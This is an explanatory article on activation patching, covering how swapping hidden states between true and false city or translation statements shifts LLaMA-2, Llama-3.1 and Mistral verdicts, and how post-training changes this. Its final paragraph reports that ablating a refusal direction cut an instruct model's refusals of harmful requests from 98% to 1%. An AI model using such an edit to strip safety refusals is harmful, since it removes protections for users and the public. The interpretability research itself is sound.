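# Activation patching of true-or-false judgements: how replacing one token's hidden state changes a language model's verdict on a statement

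## How a hidden state is copied from one prompt into another

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the model on two slightly different texts, stores an internal vector from one run, inserts it into the other run and checks whether the output changes. In experiments on true-or-false judgements, one text ends in a true statement and the other in a false one, and the output is the model's verdict. The main aim is to find which word and which layer the vector has to come from to change that verdict.

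A good running example is a pair of sentences from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that differ only in the city they name. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, and "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true.

### From tokens to a verdict

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts. A token's position is its place in the prompt. If every word of the Chicago sentence is a single token, and we count from the start of the sentence, "Chicago" has position 4, "Canada" position 7 and the full stop position 8.

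The model turns each token into a starting vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. The hidden state h(i, l) is this total at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) is the starting vector.

Every layer has two components. Attention moves information from one position to another, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, each layer performs the update

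h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a(i, l) is what attention adds and m(i, l) is what the MLP adds. Attention at position i can draw on h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1) and so on up to h(i, l−1), but on nothing to the right of i. It looks only backwards. The hidden states over "Chicago" therefore cannot contain anything about Canada, at any layer, and the earliest position at which the model could register that the statement is false is the one over "Canada" itself. Only the last position of the prompt has access to all of it.

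The model also makes its prediction at that last position. It uses the final hidden state there to compute a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

To get a verdict from a model that predicts the next token, researchers write a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the case to be answered. Marks and Tegmark's prompt opens with a statement that Tokyo is in Japan, labelled TRUE, and a statement that Hanoi is in Poland, labelled FALSE. The Chicago sentence follows, then the words "This statement is:" with the label missing. The examples make TRUE or FALSE the natural next token, so researchers can use the model's probabilities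 for the two as a proxy for its judgement. On the simple count above, "This statement is:" takes up positions 9 to 12, so the model predicts the label at position 12.

### The three runs

Patching copies a hidden state from a source prompt into a target prompt. In this example, the Toronto prompt is the source and the Chicago prompt is the target.

1. In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the Toronto prompt and stores h(i, l) for every position and layer.
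2. In the target run, the researcher runs the model on the Chicago prompt, changes nothing and records the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the Chicago prompt again, but at one chosen position and layer overwrites the hidden state with the stored one from the Toronto run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the researcher records the probabilities once more.

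A sweep repeats the patched run for each combination of position and layer, starting each time from a fresh copy of the target run, and produces a grid of effects. With 12 positions and 32 layers, a sweep takes 384 patched runs. Marks and Tegmark ran a sweep of this kind on LLaMA-2-13B.

Because the residual stream is a running total, the new vector includes everything that the earlier layers added at that position in the source run. The patch does not change the states at other positions at the point where it is applied. If the researcher replaces the "Chicago" state with the "Toronto" state after layer 10, the positions to its right still contain information from "Chicago" that they received in layers 1 to 10, so the patched run is a mixture of the two prompts.

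The model's architecture also determines some of the grid in advance. The two prompts are identical to the left of position 4, so their hidden states there are identical and patching them changes nothing. Patching position 4 at layer 0 is equivalent to typing "Toronto" into the prompt, so it reproduces the source run in full. Patching position 12 after the last layer reproduces the source run's prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. Patching any other position after the last layer does nothing, because no later layer can move the change to position 12. These results would hold even for an untrained network, so a sweep is informative only between these fixed points, where it can show how the effect gets from the city name to the final colon.

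### Why the two prompts need the same number of tokens

The procedure pairs position i in one prompt with position i in the other, so it makes sense only if the prompts line up token by token. If the tokenizer splits the replacement city into two tokens, everything after the name moves one place to the right. Position 8 is then "Canada" in the source prompt but the full stop in the target prompt, so copying h(8, l) would insert a country name's state at a punctuation mark. The output might well change, but it would be impossible to tell whether the cause was the truth of the statement or the misplaced word. In GPT-2 there is a further mismatch, because the starting vector h(i, 0) includes a code for the position.

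*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes making the second prompt by replacing words with similar ones that take up the same number of tokens. The other common way, adding random noise to the vectors of the original words, leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Researchers can use prompts of different lengths if they match positions by role, for example full stop with full stop, but then they have to decide by hand which positions correspond.

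### Shifts and flips

The usual measure of the verdict is the log-probability difference,

D = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

for the next token. Above zero the model favours TRUE, below zero FALSE. The conversion from scores to probabilities divides both probabilities by the same total, and this total cancels in the subtraction, so D is also the plain difference between the two logits. That is convenient. A component that makes both labels more likely by the same factor, perhaps because it responds to the format of the prompt, leaves D where it was.

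How large a change in D is depends on how far apart the two prompts were to begin with. The normalized effect takes account of this:

normalized effect = (D patched − D target) / (D source − D target)

The score is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if the patched run reaches the source run's value. Zhang and Nanda scale the logit difference in the same way. Marks and Tegmark's normalized indirect effect has the same form, but they use differences in probability rather than log probability, and they average over many statements before normalizing.

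The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the measures behave.

| Run (invented values) | D | Normalized effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source run, Toronto | +2.0 | 1 | TRUE |
| Target run, Chicago | −3.0 | 0 | FALSE |
| Patch A | −1.0 | 0.4 | FALSE |
| Patch B | +0.5 | 0.7 | TRUE |

In the target run, FALSE is about 20 times as probable as TRUE. Patch A reduces this ratio to less than 3, but the model still answers FALSE, so the change is called a shift. Patch B moves D across zero, which changes the answer to TRUE and is called a flip.

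Whether a given effect flips the answer depends on the starting value of D. D crosses zero when the normalized effect exceeds −D target / (D source − D target), which is 0.6 in the table. For a pair of prompts with D at −1 for the target and +4 for the source, the gap is still 5, but the threshold is only 0.2. An effect of 0.4, the same as that of patch A, would then change the answer to TRUE. A count of flips therefore depends on both the size of the patch's effect and how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

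For a related reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer continuous measures such as D for exploratory work. Usually many components contribute to an answer. A measure that changes only when their total effect crosses a threshold can miss a sizeable contributor, or attribute the whole change to whichever component pushed the total past the threshold.

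### Two directions

So far the true statement has been the source and the false one the target. Researchers can also copy a state from the Chicago run into the Toronto run to see whether the model stops answering TRUE. The two directions are separate experiments on the same pair of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that they are not symmetric.

The formula for the normalized effect stays the same. With the invented values above, the target now has D = +2 and the source has D = −3. If a patch lowers D to +0.5, the effect is (0.5 − 2) / (−3 − 2) = 0.3, which is a shift because D is still positive. A flip requires an effect above 0.4 in this direction and above 0.6 in the other, because D is closer to zero for the TRUE verdict (+2) than for the FALSE verdict (−3).

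Much of the literature calls the two directions denoising and noising, with a "clean" prompt on which the model behaves as desired and a "corrupted" one on which it does not. These terms fit true-or-false judgements poorly, because the Chicago prompt is an ordinary prompt whose correct answer is FALSE.

### Where the method came from

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug affects a disease directly, but it also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated components of a language model as the intermediate step.

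They studied gender bias. In one of their examples, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To measure how much of this difference passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man". This is the same procedure as the patched run, except that it replaces one neuron's value instead of a whole hidden state. They also pointed out that a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

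In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It replaces the vector that a model creates at some location on input i with the vector it creates at that location on input j. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and identified locations by role, such as the word that differs between the two sentences, so their inputs did not need equal lengths. To go beyond finding influential vectors, they wrote down a small algorithm for the task, worked out how its answer would change if one of its variables took the value from another input, and checked whether swapping vectors in BERT changed BERT's answer in the same way.

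Meng and colleagues then produced the grid of results by token position and layer that later work on true and false statements adopted. Their method, causal tracing, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's vectors, and restored one hidden state at a time from the run without noise. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

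Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for the same family of techniques.

### Reading a state and changing it

Patching is an intervention, unlike probing, an older method that takes less computation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To probe for truth, a researcher could collect the hidden states at the full stop of a few hundred true and false statements, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it does well, the hidden states carry information that separates true statements from false ones, at least in that collection.

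Probing does not involve the model's own answer, so a probe can succeed on information that the later layers never use. Vig and colleagues object that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without affecting what the model predicts. They add that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe learned during its own training. An intervention avoids both problems because the researcher measures a change in the model's output and needs no second classifier. It takes more computation, though, because every patch requires a run of the model, whereas a researcher can store the hidden states once and train any number of probes on them.

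Geiger and colleagues applied both probing and swapping to the same 36 locations in BERT. Probes identified the relation between the two words that differ, such as whether one is a narrower term for the other, with high accuracy at 34 of the locations. This suggests that BERT keeps the relation almost everywhere, but it doesn't show which of these copies affect its answer. For the swaps, they used a random trial to pick the most promising location and ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset of 2,678. The swaps gave a much narrower result, with BERT's answers changing as the algorithm predicted within several groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one location in full.

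## The LLaMA-2 experiment: replacing one state at a time

Marks and Tegmark wanted to study how a language model represents the truth of a statement, and they first had to choose which hidden states to study. A 40-layer model produces more than a thousand hidden states for a prompt of a few dozen tokens. They used the patching sweep to narrow the choice. The sweep takes up a short section of their paper, and most of the rest is about the states it helped them pick.

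Marks and Tegmark's preprint of October 2023 contains two sweeps, one on LLaMA-13B and one on LLaMA-2-13B, both with a prompt about Spanish words. The version published at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024 contains six, covering three sizes of LLaMA-2 on two kinds of statement. Meta released the LLaMA-2 models in 2023 and has since replaced them with newer generations. The three sizes have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. All three are base models, with no further training to follow instructions, so the labelled examples in the prompt have to show them what kind of answer to give.

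### The prompt and the measure

The COLM version uses the few-shot city prompt from the running example, with the Toronto prompt as the source and the Chicago prompt as the target. Marks and Tegmark recorded the log-probability difference D after each replacement. They take a larger D to mean that the replaced state matters more for the verdict.

They did not normalize D in the sweep or sort the patches into flips and shifts. This is not a problem within one grid, because every patched run starts from the same target run and so from the same D. Comparing grids is harder, because D has more room to rise in a model where it starts at −6 on the Chicago prompt than in one where it starts at −2. A bigger rise in the first model therefore need not mean that the replaced state matters more there.

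The preprint used a different measure, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If the two labels share nearly all of the probability between them, this equals tanh(D/2), which flattens out towards −1 and +1. A patch that raises D from −6 to −3 cuts FALSE from about 400 times as probable as TRUE to 20 times, but raises the preprint's measure only from −0.995 to −0.905. A patch that raises D from −1.5 to +1.5, also by 3, moves the measure from −0.64 to +0.64. The preprint's grids therefore show the most contrast for patches that make the two labels nearly equally probable or reverse which is more probable, and they can hide a large shift in D when the model strongly favoured one label before the patch. The log probabilities used in the COLM version don't flatten out in this way.

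The preprint also contradicts itself about the direction of copying. It calls the false prompt "clean" and the true one "corrupted", and its main text describes copying states from the false prompt into the true one, but the figure caption describes the reverse. The caption must be right, because Marks and Tegmark were looking for patches that raise P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), and states from the true prompt should do that. In the COLM version, every grid clearly shows a false statement receiving states from a true one. Neither version includes a sweep in the opposite direction, so the grids show only which states can push a verdict towards TRUE. Different states might push it towards FALSE.

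### The two datasets

The statements follow the templates of two datasets that Marks and Tegmark built for the rest of their study.

The first dataset, cities, uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Marks and Tegmark took the cities from the geographical database Geonames. They kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognized countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. Each city appears in one true statement and one false one. "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is one of the true statements, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is one of the false ones.

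The false statements use wrong countries drawn at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if every country had been equally likely to serve as the wrong answer, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the country alone.

The second dataset, sp_en_trans, uses the template "The Spanish word '[Spanish word]' means '[English word]'". Half of the words are paired with their correct translation and half with a random English word from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" is true, and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" is false. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the list by hand and deleted words with several possible translations.

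In the cities dataset, the true and false statements about a city differ in the country. The sweep changes the city instead, which has two advantages. First, it keeps the number of tokens the same. Replacing "Canada" with "the United States" in the Chicago sentence would add tokens. Second, it leaves the words "is in Canada" between the changed word and the full stop. If the country changed, its state would be right beside the full stop, and it would be hard to tell a state that holds the new word from one that holds something about the whole sentence. The preprint's Spanish prompt has this weakness. Marks and Tegmark made its last statement, that "uno" means "floor", true by changing "floor" to "one", so only a closing quotation mark and a full stop separate the changed word from "This statement is:".

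### One pair of prompts for each grid

Each grid appears to come from a single pair of prompts. The text of both versions describes one prompt and one altered copy, and mentions no averaging. The caption to the six COLM grids says they show results for the false inputs printed beside them, with the first printed token changed, and gives each token's index in the full prompt. An average over many statements would have no single text or fixed indices to print. This is hard to confirm from the code, because the README of Marks and Tegmark's public repository describes scripts for generating hidden states, training probes and running the later interventions, but none for the sweep.

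The sweep used only one pair of statements, which limits what it can support. Chicago and Toronto are different words that appear differently in the training text, so the effect of a patch could come partly from differences other than whether the city is in Canada. With one pair, we can't average out those differences or estimate how often the same states would matter in other cases. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later averaged a similar sweep over 238 pairs of city statements and 25 pairs of Spanish ones.

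However, Marks and Tegmark needed the sweep only to choose which hidden states to study, and one pair is a reasonable start for that. If they had chosen the wrong states, their probes and later interventions, which used whole datasets, would probably have failed.

### What the grid shows in any model

To see how much of the grid the architecture fixes in advance, it helps to write down the difference between the two runs at each position and layer:

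δ(i, l) = h source(i, l) − h target(i, l)

Patching the state at position i after layer l is the same as adding δ(i, l) to the target run's state, so the patch does nothing where δ is zero.

δ is always zero to the left of the city name. In the few-shot prompt, this stretch consists of both examples and their labels, followed by the words "The city of". The model may still rely heavily on the examples, but it relies on them equally in both runs, and the sweep can only detect what differs. Marks and Tegmark's grids omit this stretch and begin at the changed word. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and its grid includes the corresponding stretch. In its sweep over every text token, patching a token before the changed word never altered the answer.

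At layer 0, before any attention has taken place, δ is also zero at every position to the right of the city name. The table lists all the fixed results for LLaMA-2-13B.

| Position | Layer | Effect of the patch | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything before the city name | Any | None | The states are identical in both runs |
| City name | 0 | Full | The patch amounts to rewriting the statement |
| Anything after the city name | 0 | None | The tokens are the same in both prompts |
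| Final colon | 40 | Full | The patch amounts to copying the answer |
| Anything before the final colon | 40 | None | No later layer can carry the change to the colon |

The cells next to these are almost as predictable. After layer 1, only one round of attention could have passed on information about "Chicago", so replacing the state over the name should work nearly as well as retyping it. One layer before the end, replacing the colon's state should transfer nearly the whole answer. The sweep was therefore bound to find an effect over the city name in the early layers and another over the final colon in the late ones. Its informative results are the layers where the first effect stops and the second starts.

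The model could bring information about the city and the country directly from their positions to the final colon and compare them there. The grid would then show an early effect at the city name, a late effect at the colon and no effect at the tokens between them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports this pattern in a trained model that had to answer with a letter. When the researchers changed a word for a shape, that word had an effect up to about layer 20 and the colon had an effect from layer 23. No single token between the two changed the answer at any layer.

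### The three groups

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of hidden states whose replacement affected the model's verdict. The first is at the changed city name (position 4 in the simple count used earlier), the second at the last word of the statement and its full stop (positions 7 and 8), and the third at the last token of the prompt (position 12). They give layer numbers only for the second group, but the first must begin at layer 0 and the third must continue to layer 40.

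They take the states over the city name to hold the model's representation of "Chicago" or "Toronto". There is little reason to dispute this, because those states cannot contain the country, which comes later in the sentence. A patch there therefore swaps one city for another, and the model computes again whether the statement is true.

Besides patching the hidden states over the final colon, Marks and Tegmark applied the model's decoder head directly to them. The decoder head computes the scores for the next token and normally receives only the output of the last layer. For these states, it gave the highest scores to "true", "True" and "TRUE".

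This means that the model has reached its verdict by this point, since it would answer with some form of "true" even if it skipped the remaining layers. The examples in the prompt use only capitals, so a state that also favours "true" and "True" seems to hold the answer in a more general form, with the spelling not completely settled. A patch in this group copies a finished answer from one run to the other, so we can't learn from the changed verdict how the model reached it.

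Decoding is needed because a patch at the last position can have an effect even if the answer is not yet there. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patching the final colon has an effect from layer 23 onwards, but until layer 29 the colon holds what the study calls a pointer, which the model has not yet turned into a letter. Inserting the source's pointer worked best at layer 24, in about 79% of cases. The colon carries the letter itself only from layer 30. Similarly, a patch in the earliest layers of LLaMA-2's third group might pass on an intermediate result that the decoder head cannot read.

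The remaining states, over "Canada" and the full stop, also influence whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE, though nothing in the architecture required them to. "Canada" is the first position at which the model has received enough of the statement to judge it, and the full stop comes directly after. Marks and Tegmark therefore hypothesize that the model works out the statement's truth value at these positions and stores it there, although information about something closely related to truth could have the same effect.

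The tokens at these positions are identical in both prompts, so copying the full stop's state from the Toronto run doesn't bring in a different token. δ(8, l) can contain only what the model computed differently because the sentence began with a different city. Some of that could simply be the city's name, passed along to later positions. But "is" and "in" also come after the city and could carry its name just as well, and the sweep found no group of influential states at those tokens. The effect reappears exactly where the country becomes available, which fits a comparison of city and country better than a copy of the city's name.

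When the full stop's state comes from the Toronto run, the state over "Chicago" stays the same, and the model could still use it at the final colon to judge the statement false. But the verdict moves towards TRUE, so by those layers the model must be relying at least partly on the state at the end of the statement.

It is less clear how much "Canada" and the full stop each contribute to the verdict. A patch over "Canada" may affect the final colon directly, through attention to that position, or indirectly, through attention to the full stop, which has already taken in information from "Canada". The sweep measures only the combined effect. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) looked more closely at how information about a sentence moves into its full stop, in GPT-2 and other models.

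A patch also replaces the whole vector, which in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 numbers, according to Marks and Tegmark. Only a small part of the information in that vector may concern whether the statement is true. The sweep cannot separate that part from the rest, so Marks and Tegmark go on to move states along a single direction in the same paper.

### Why the effects start and stop at certain layers

In the preprint, Marks and Tegmark put the middle group at layers 7 to 13 in LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 in LLaMA-2-13B. In the COLM version, they end the group at layer 15 over the full stop in LLaMA-2-13B. The one-layer difference is unimportant because the two versions use different statements and measures, and the effect fades over several layers, so choosing the last layer requires a judgement. All of these numbers put the end of the group roughly a third of the way up a 40-layer model.

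The first of these layers is not exactly where information about truth appears, and the last is not exactly where it disappears.

Suppose the model moves most of the information from "Chicago" and "Canada" into the full stop between layers 5 and 10. A patch over the full stop at layer 3 would insert a state from the Toronto run, but the later layers would then add information from the Chicago prompt, which would outweigh the patch. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives a clear case of this in a model that has to find the correct description when researchers swap the names in its input. The decision depends on certain marker tokens that come after the names. Restoring the markers' states before layer 13 had no effect, because information from the swapped names entered the markers again in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the markers after those layers repaired the decision completely. The first layer of a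 group therefore shows roughly when a position has finished taking in the relevant information, a process that may have started some layers earlier.

The last layer of a group depends on when later positions read the information at the full stop. After that, replacing the state there has no effect. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) interprets its sweep this way. In that experiment, a model writes a sentence of a given length, and the researchers copy in states from a prompt that asks for a different length. At the token that names the unit of length, the patch works up to layer 18. They conclude that a later token reads the information around that layer, and that any information left at the unit token has no effect from layer 19 onwards.

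So in LLaMA-2-13B, the full stop may well hold information about truth after layer 15, and a probe could find it there, but the model has mostly stopped using it for this verdict. Similarly, the state over the city name stops affecting the verdict once its information has reached the positions at the end of the statement, even though it still represents the city.

Marks and Tegmark used the end of the group to choose a state for their probes. They argue in the preprint that the last state that still influences the answer has been through the most processing, and so probably has the richest representation of truth. Their pictures of the hidden states give this some support. In LLaMA-2-13B they compared the cities statements with negated versions such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada". In layer 6, an early layer, true and false statements separate along the same line in both sets but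 in opposite directions, so the true statements in one set lie on the same side as the false statements in the other. By layer 15 the two directions roughly agree.

One interpretation they offer is that the model first represents something like a close association between the city and the country, and only later a feature that tracks truth in both plain and negated statements. The association correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. If this is right, patches at different layers of the middle group might change the verdict by transferring different kinds of information. The sweep would not reveal this difference, because neither prompt contains a negation and either kind of information would push the answer towards TRUE.

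### The exception in the largest model

In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, the effect appears over the full stop for both the city statement and the Spanish one. In LLaMA-2-70B, it appears there for the city statement but not the Spanish one. Marks and Tegmark call the largest model "context-dependent" in this respect but do not explain why.

The verdict in the 70B model still has to depend on the changed word, because that word is the only difference between the two prompts. Information about it must therefore reach the final colon, even though replacing the state over the full stop has no strong effect. Perhaps the model compares the Spanish word with its supposed translation only at the colon, using information taken directly from both. Or it may work out the answer earlier but spread it over several positions, such as the closing quotation mark, the full stop and the words "This statement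 is". Replacing one of these states would then do little, because the colon would still get the old information from the others.

Replacing one state at a time cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but replacing all the states between the statement's last word and the colon at once would help. The verdict should change if the answer is spread over those states, and stay the same if the colon's state takes its information directly from the two words. Marks and Tegmark do not report a test of this kind.

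It is also too early to attribute the exception to model size. Only one of the three models is large, and it was tested on a single Spanish pair, so another pair of words might have given a different grid in the same model. The sweep by Du and colleagues included 25 Spanish pairs, but it does not settle the question because its models had about 7 and 8 billion parameters, close in size to the smallest LLaMA-2.

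## Repetitions on more statements, later models and post-trained versions

Du and colleagues averaged their sweep over many pairs of statements, whereas each of Marks and Tegmark's grids appears to rest on one pair. To find out what post-training changes inside a model, they compared three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3: the base model, the Instruct model and a model trained further only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is usually the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

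### Lining up hundreds of pairs

To average over pairs, Du and colleagues needed the tokens to line up across all the statements in a dataset, not only within each pair. They kept only the statements that fit the dataset's most common token pattern, between a third and a half of the total. In the cities dataset, that pattern has three tokens for the city and one for the country.

They then matched each true statement with a false one with the same object but a different subject. For example, they paired "The city of Paris is in France" with "The city of Seattle is in France". When no unused false statement was left, they reused an earlier one, so the pairs are not fully independent.

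Their few-shot prompt has four labelled examples, two true and two false. For the cities dataset, the examples place Dar es Salaam and Kozhikode each once in the right country and once in a wrong one, so neither city appears with only one label. The order of the examples varies from pair to pair but is the same for both statements in a pair.

With the longer city names, patching one token of the name at layer 0 may no longer have the full effect. If a name has three tokens and the sweep replaces them one at a time, each patch mixes pieces of two names. A weak effect at one token therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the city.

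### Subject, object and "last token"

In both model families, Du and colleagues found strong effects at the subject, the object and the last token. The first two match the LLaMA-2 grids, where patching the city name or the country also changed the verdict. The effect at the country is again more informative, because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

It isn't clear which token Du and colleagues mean by the last one. It could be the colon at the end of the prompt, which has to be among the influential positions if the grid includes it. But they also write that they patched the final statement, and most of the token patterns they list end with its full stop. If the grid stops there, the last token is the full stop, and the grid excludes the words "This statement is:".

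A later step in their study gives some evidence that patching the full stop had an effect. They used the sweep to decide where to look for a truth direction, and chose the last token of the statement, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. This would have been an odd choice if the sweep had shown no effect at the full stop. Both models have 32 layers, so layer 12 is proportionally as deep as layer 15 of 40, where Marks and Tegmark ended the middle group in LLaMA-2-13B.

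If the last token is the full stop, the new grids repeat the first two LLaMA-2 groups on many more statements but do not test the group at the colon. If the last token is the colon, the full stop is missing from the list of influential positions, which would be a real difference from LLaMA-2. Even then, the normalization might have removed a moderate effect at the full stop.

### What the normalization can hide

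Du and colleagues recorded the log-probability difference D after each patch and averaged it over the pairs. They then divided the range between the lowest and highest averages into 20 equal bins. They set averages in the lower 10 bins to 0 and those in the upper 10 bins to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

This makes the heatmaps easier to read, but it hides every effect in the lower half of the range. Suppose the averages run from −3, where the patch does nothing, to +2, as in the invented Chicago and Toronto example. The cut-off is then −0.5, so patch A, which raised D to −1, would appear in the grid as 0, the same as a patch with no effect.

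The cut-off also need not match the value of D at which the verdict changes. If the averages run from −1 to +4, the cut-off is +1.5, so a patch that raises D from −1 to +1 flips the answer to TRUE but still appears as 0.

So the finding that only three places matter means that only three passed the halfway mark. If a model spread its verdict over several tokens, as LLaMA-2-70B may do for the Spanish statement, each could fall below the mark, and the grid would look empty there.

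### How similar the grids are before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared versions of a model by calculating the Pearson correlation between the versions' normalized grids. The table gives the results for the base and Instruct models.

| Statements | Pairs, Llama | Correlation, Llama | Pairs, Mistral | Correlation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 238 | 0.9923 | 229 | 0.9896 |
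| Cities, negated | 215 | 0.9853 | 218 | 0.9878 |
| One number is larger than another | 406 | 0.9969 | 389 | 0.9838 |
| One number is smaller than another | 487 | 0.9805 | 249 | 0.9970 |
| Spanish translations | 25 | 0.9945 | 11 | 0.9959 |
| Spanish translations, negated | 33 | 0.9822 | 15 | 0.9861 |
| Facts from fine-tuning data | 55 | 0.9978 | 37 | 0.9985 |

These correlations are very high, but they would be fairly high even if the two grids differed in the middle layers, where the results are informative. Many cells are 0 in both grids because of the architecture or the normalization. Others, such as those over the subject in the earliest layers, should be high in any model that can do the task. A useful baseline would be the correlation between Llama and Mistral, which have the same number of layers and the same token pattern for cities, but Du and colleagues don't report it.

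Individual cells can differ by more. For cities in Llama, the largest difference in any cell is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it is no more than 0.2 over the subject and object. For two of the other datasets, it reaches 0.5. Post-training therefore seems to leave the main positions unchanged but to alter the strength of the effect considerably in some cells.

Post-training might leave the grids unchanged simply because its training data didn't include these facts. To check this, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 100 facts from the data used to fine-tune the SFT models and write a false version of each (last row of the table). These pairs vary in length, so the grids have only three columns: the tokens that differ between the two statements, the last token, and the average of all the others. Such coarse grids agree more easily, but they show no sign that fine-tuning moved the effects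 elsewhere.

The SFT models also have grids close to those of their base models, except for Mistral on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.0775. This SFT model gave TRUE a probability of about 78% on false statements before any patch, so TRUE remained the more probable answer even when a patch had no effect. Because the model didn't reach the correct verdict on these statements, the sweep can't find the states behind one.

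### Knowledge or truth

Du and colleagues interpret a high value in the grid as a sign that the model stores some knowledge at that token and layer. Marks and Tegmark interpret a similar pattern at the end of the statement as a representation of truth. These claims differ because knowledge that Paris is in France is a lasting property of the model, while the model has to compute whether the sentence about Seattle is true when it reads it.

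The idea that the grid shows where the model stores its facts doesn't fit the effect over the subject very well, because an early patch there only changes which city the sentence is about. The model's weights, which hold its lasting knowledge, are the same in the source and target runs. The grid shows only where information that depends on the city passes through the prompt.

The hidden state at the object, "France", might hold a fact about the city, a judgement that the city and country match, or a more general truth value, and the sweep does not show which. Du and colleagues use the grid first as a map of stored knowledge and then to find the layer that encodes truth most strongly.

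Their comparison of versions doesn't depend on the answer to this question. If the same positions and layers affect the verdict before and after post-training, that is a finding about how information moves through the model, whatever that information is.

### Moving states between versions

Two versions of a model can have similar grids and still represent statements differently. To test for this, Du and colleagues copied states from one version into the other. This is possible because post-training starts from the base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so the states have the same size and the later layers may still be able to use them.

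Du and colleagues took a state from one version's run on the true statement and inserted it into the other version's run on the false one. Patching from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the opposite direction often failed to raise D. In slides from April 2025, they describe the base model's states as working almost as well in the Instruct model as its own, and the reverse transfer as "much less effective". They present these results as heatmaps, without a summary number.

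They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations usable and adds new ones that the base model cannot use. That would explain the asymmetry, but the patch changes both the statement and the version of the model. If the patch fails, the base model may be unable to use the information about the city, or a hidden state from another version may disturb its later layers more generally.

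Copying the state from the post-trained model's run on the same false statement would separate the two, because only the version would change. If D moved a lot, the disturbance would be general. Du and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Moving the truth direction between versions

Du and colleagues also calculated a truth direction in each version, as the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, and found that the directions were very similar.

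They first used the direction as a probe, taking it from five datasets and testing it on a sixth. On the cities statements, the direction from the base Llama model classified the Instruct model's states with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own direction. Across all six test sets, the base direction did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own direction. In Mistral, it did between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better.

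They then added the direction to the model's hidden states or subtracted it, at layers 8 to 12 in Llama, to change the verdict. Their measure for false statements is

intervention effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). A score of 1 means that the model becomes certain of TRUE. This is a stricter standard than the normalized indirect effect, which reaches 1 as soon as false statements get the same value as unmodified true ones. For true statements, they measure the movement towards −1 in the same way.

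On cities, the base model's direction scored 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. The two scores differed by no more than 0.04 on any of the six datasets. In one example, the Instruct model rejected "The city of Paris is in China" with near certainty. Adding either direction raised the probability it gave TRUE to 0.94.

The same experiment on refusals shows that directions don't always transfer between versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. It refused only 1% after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction from its states, but still refused 95% when they removed the base model's refusal direction instead. Shared architecture alone therefore doesn't explain why the truth direction transferred.

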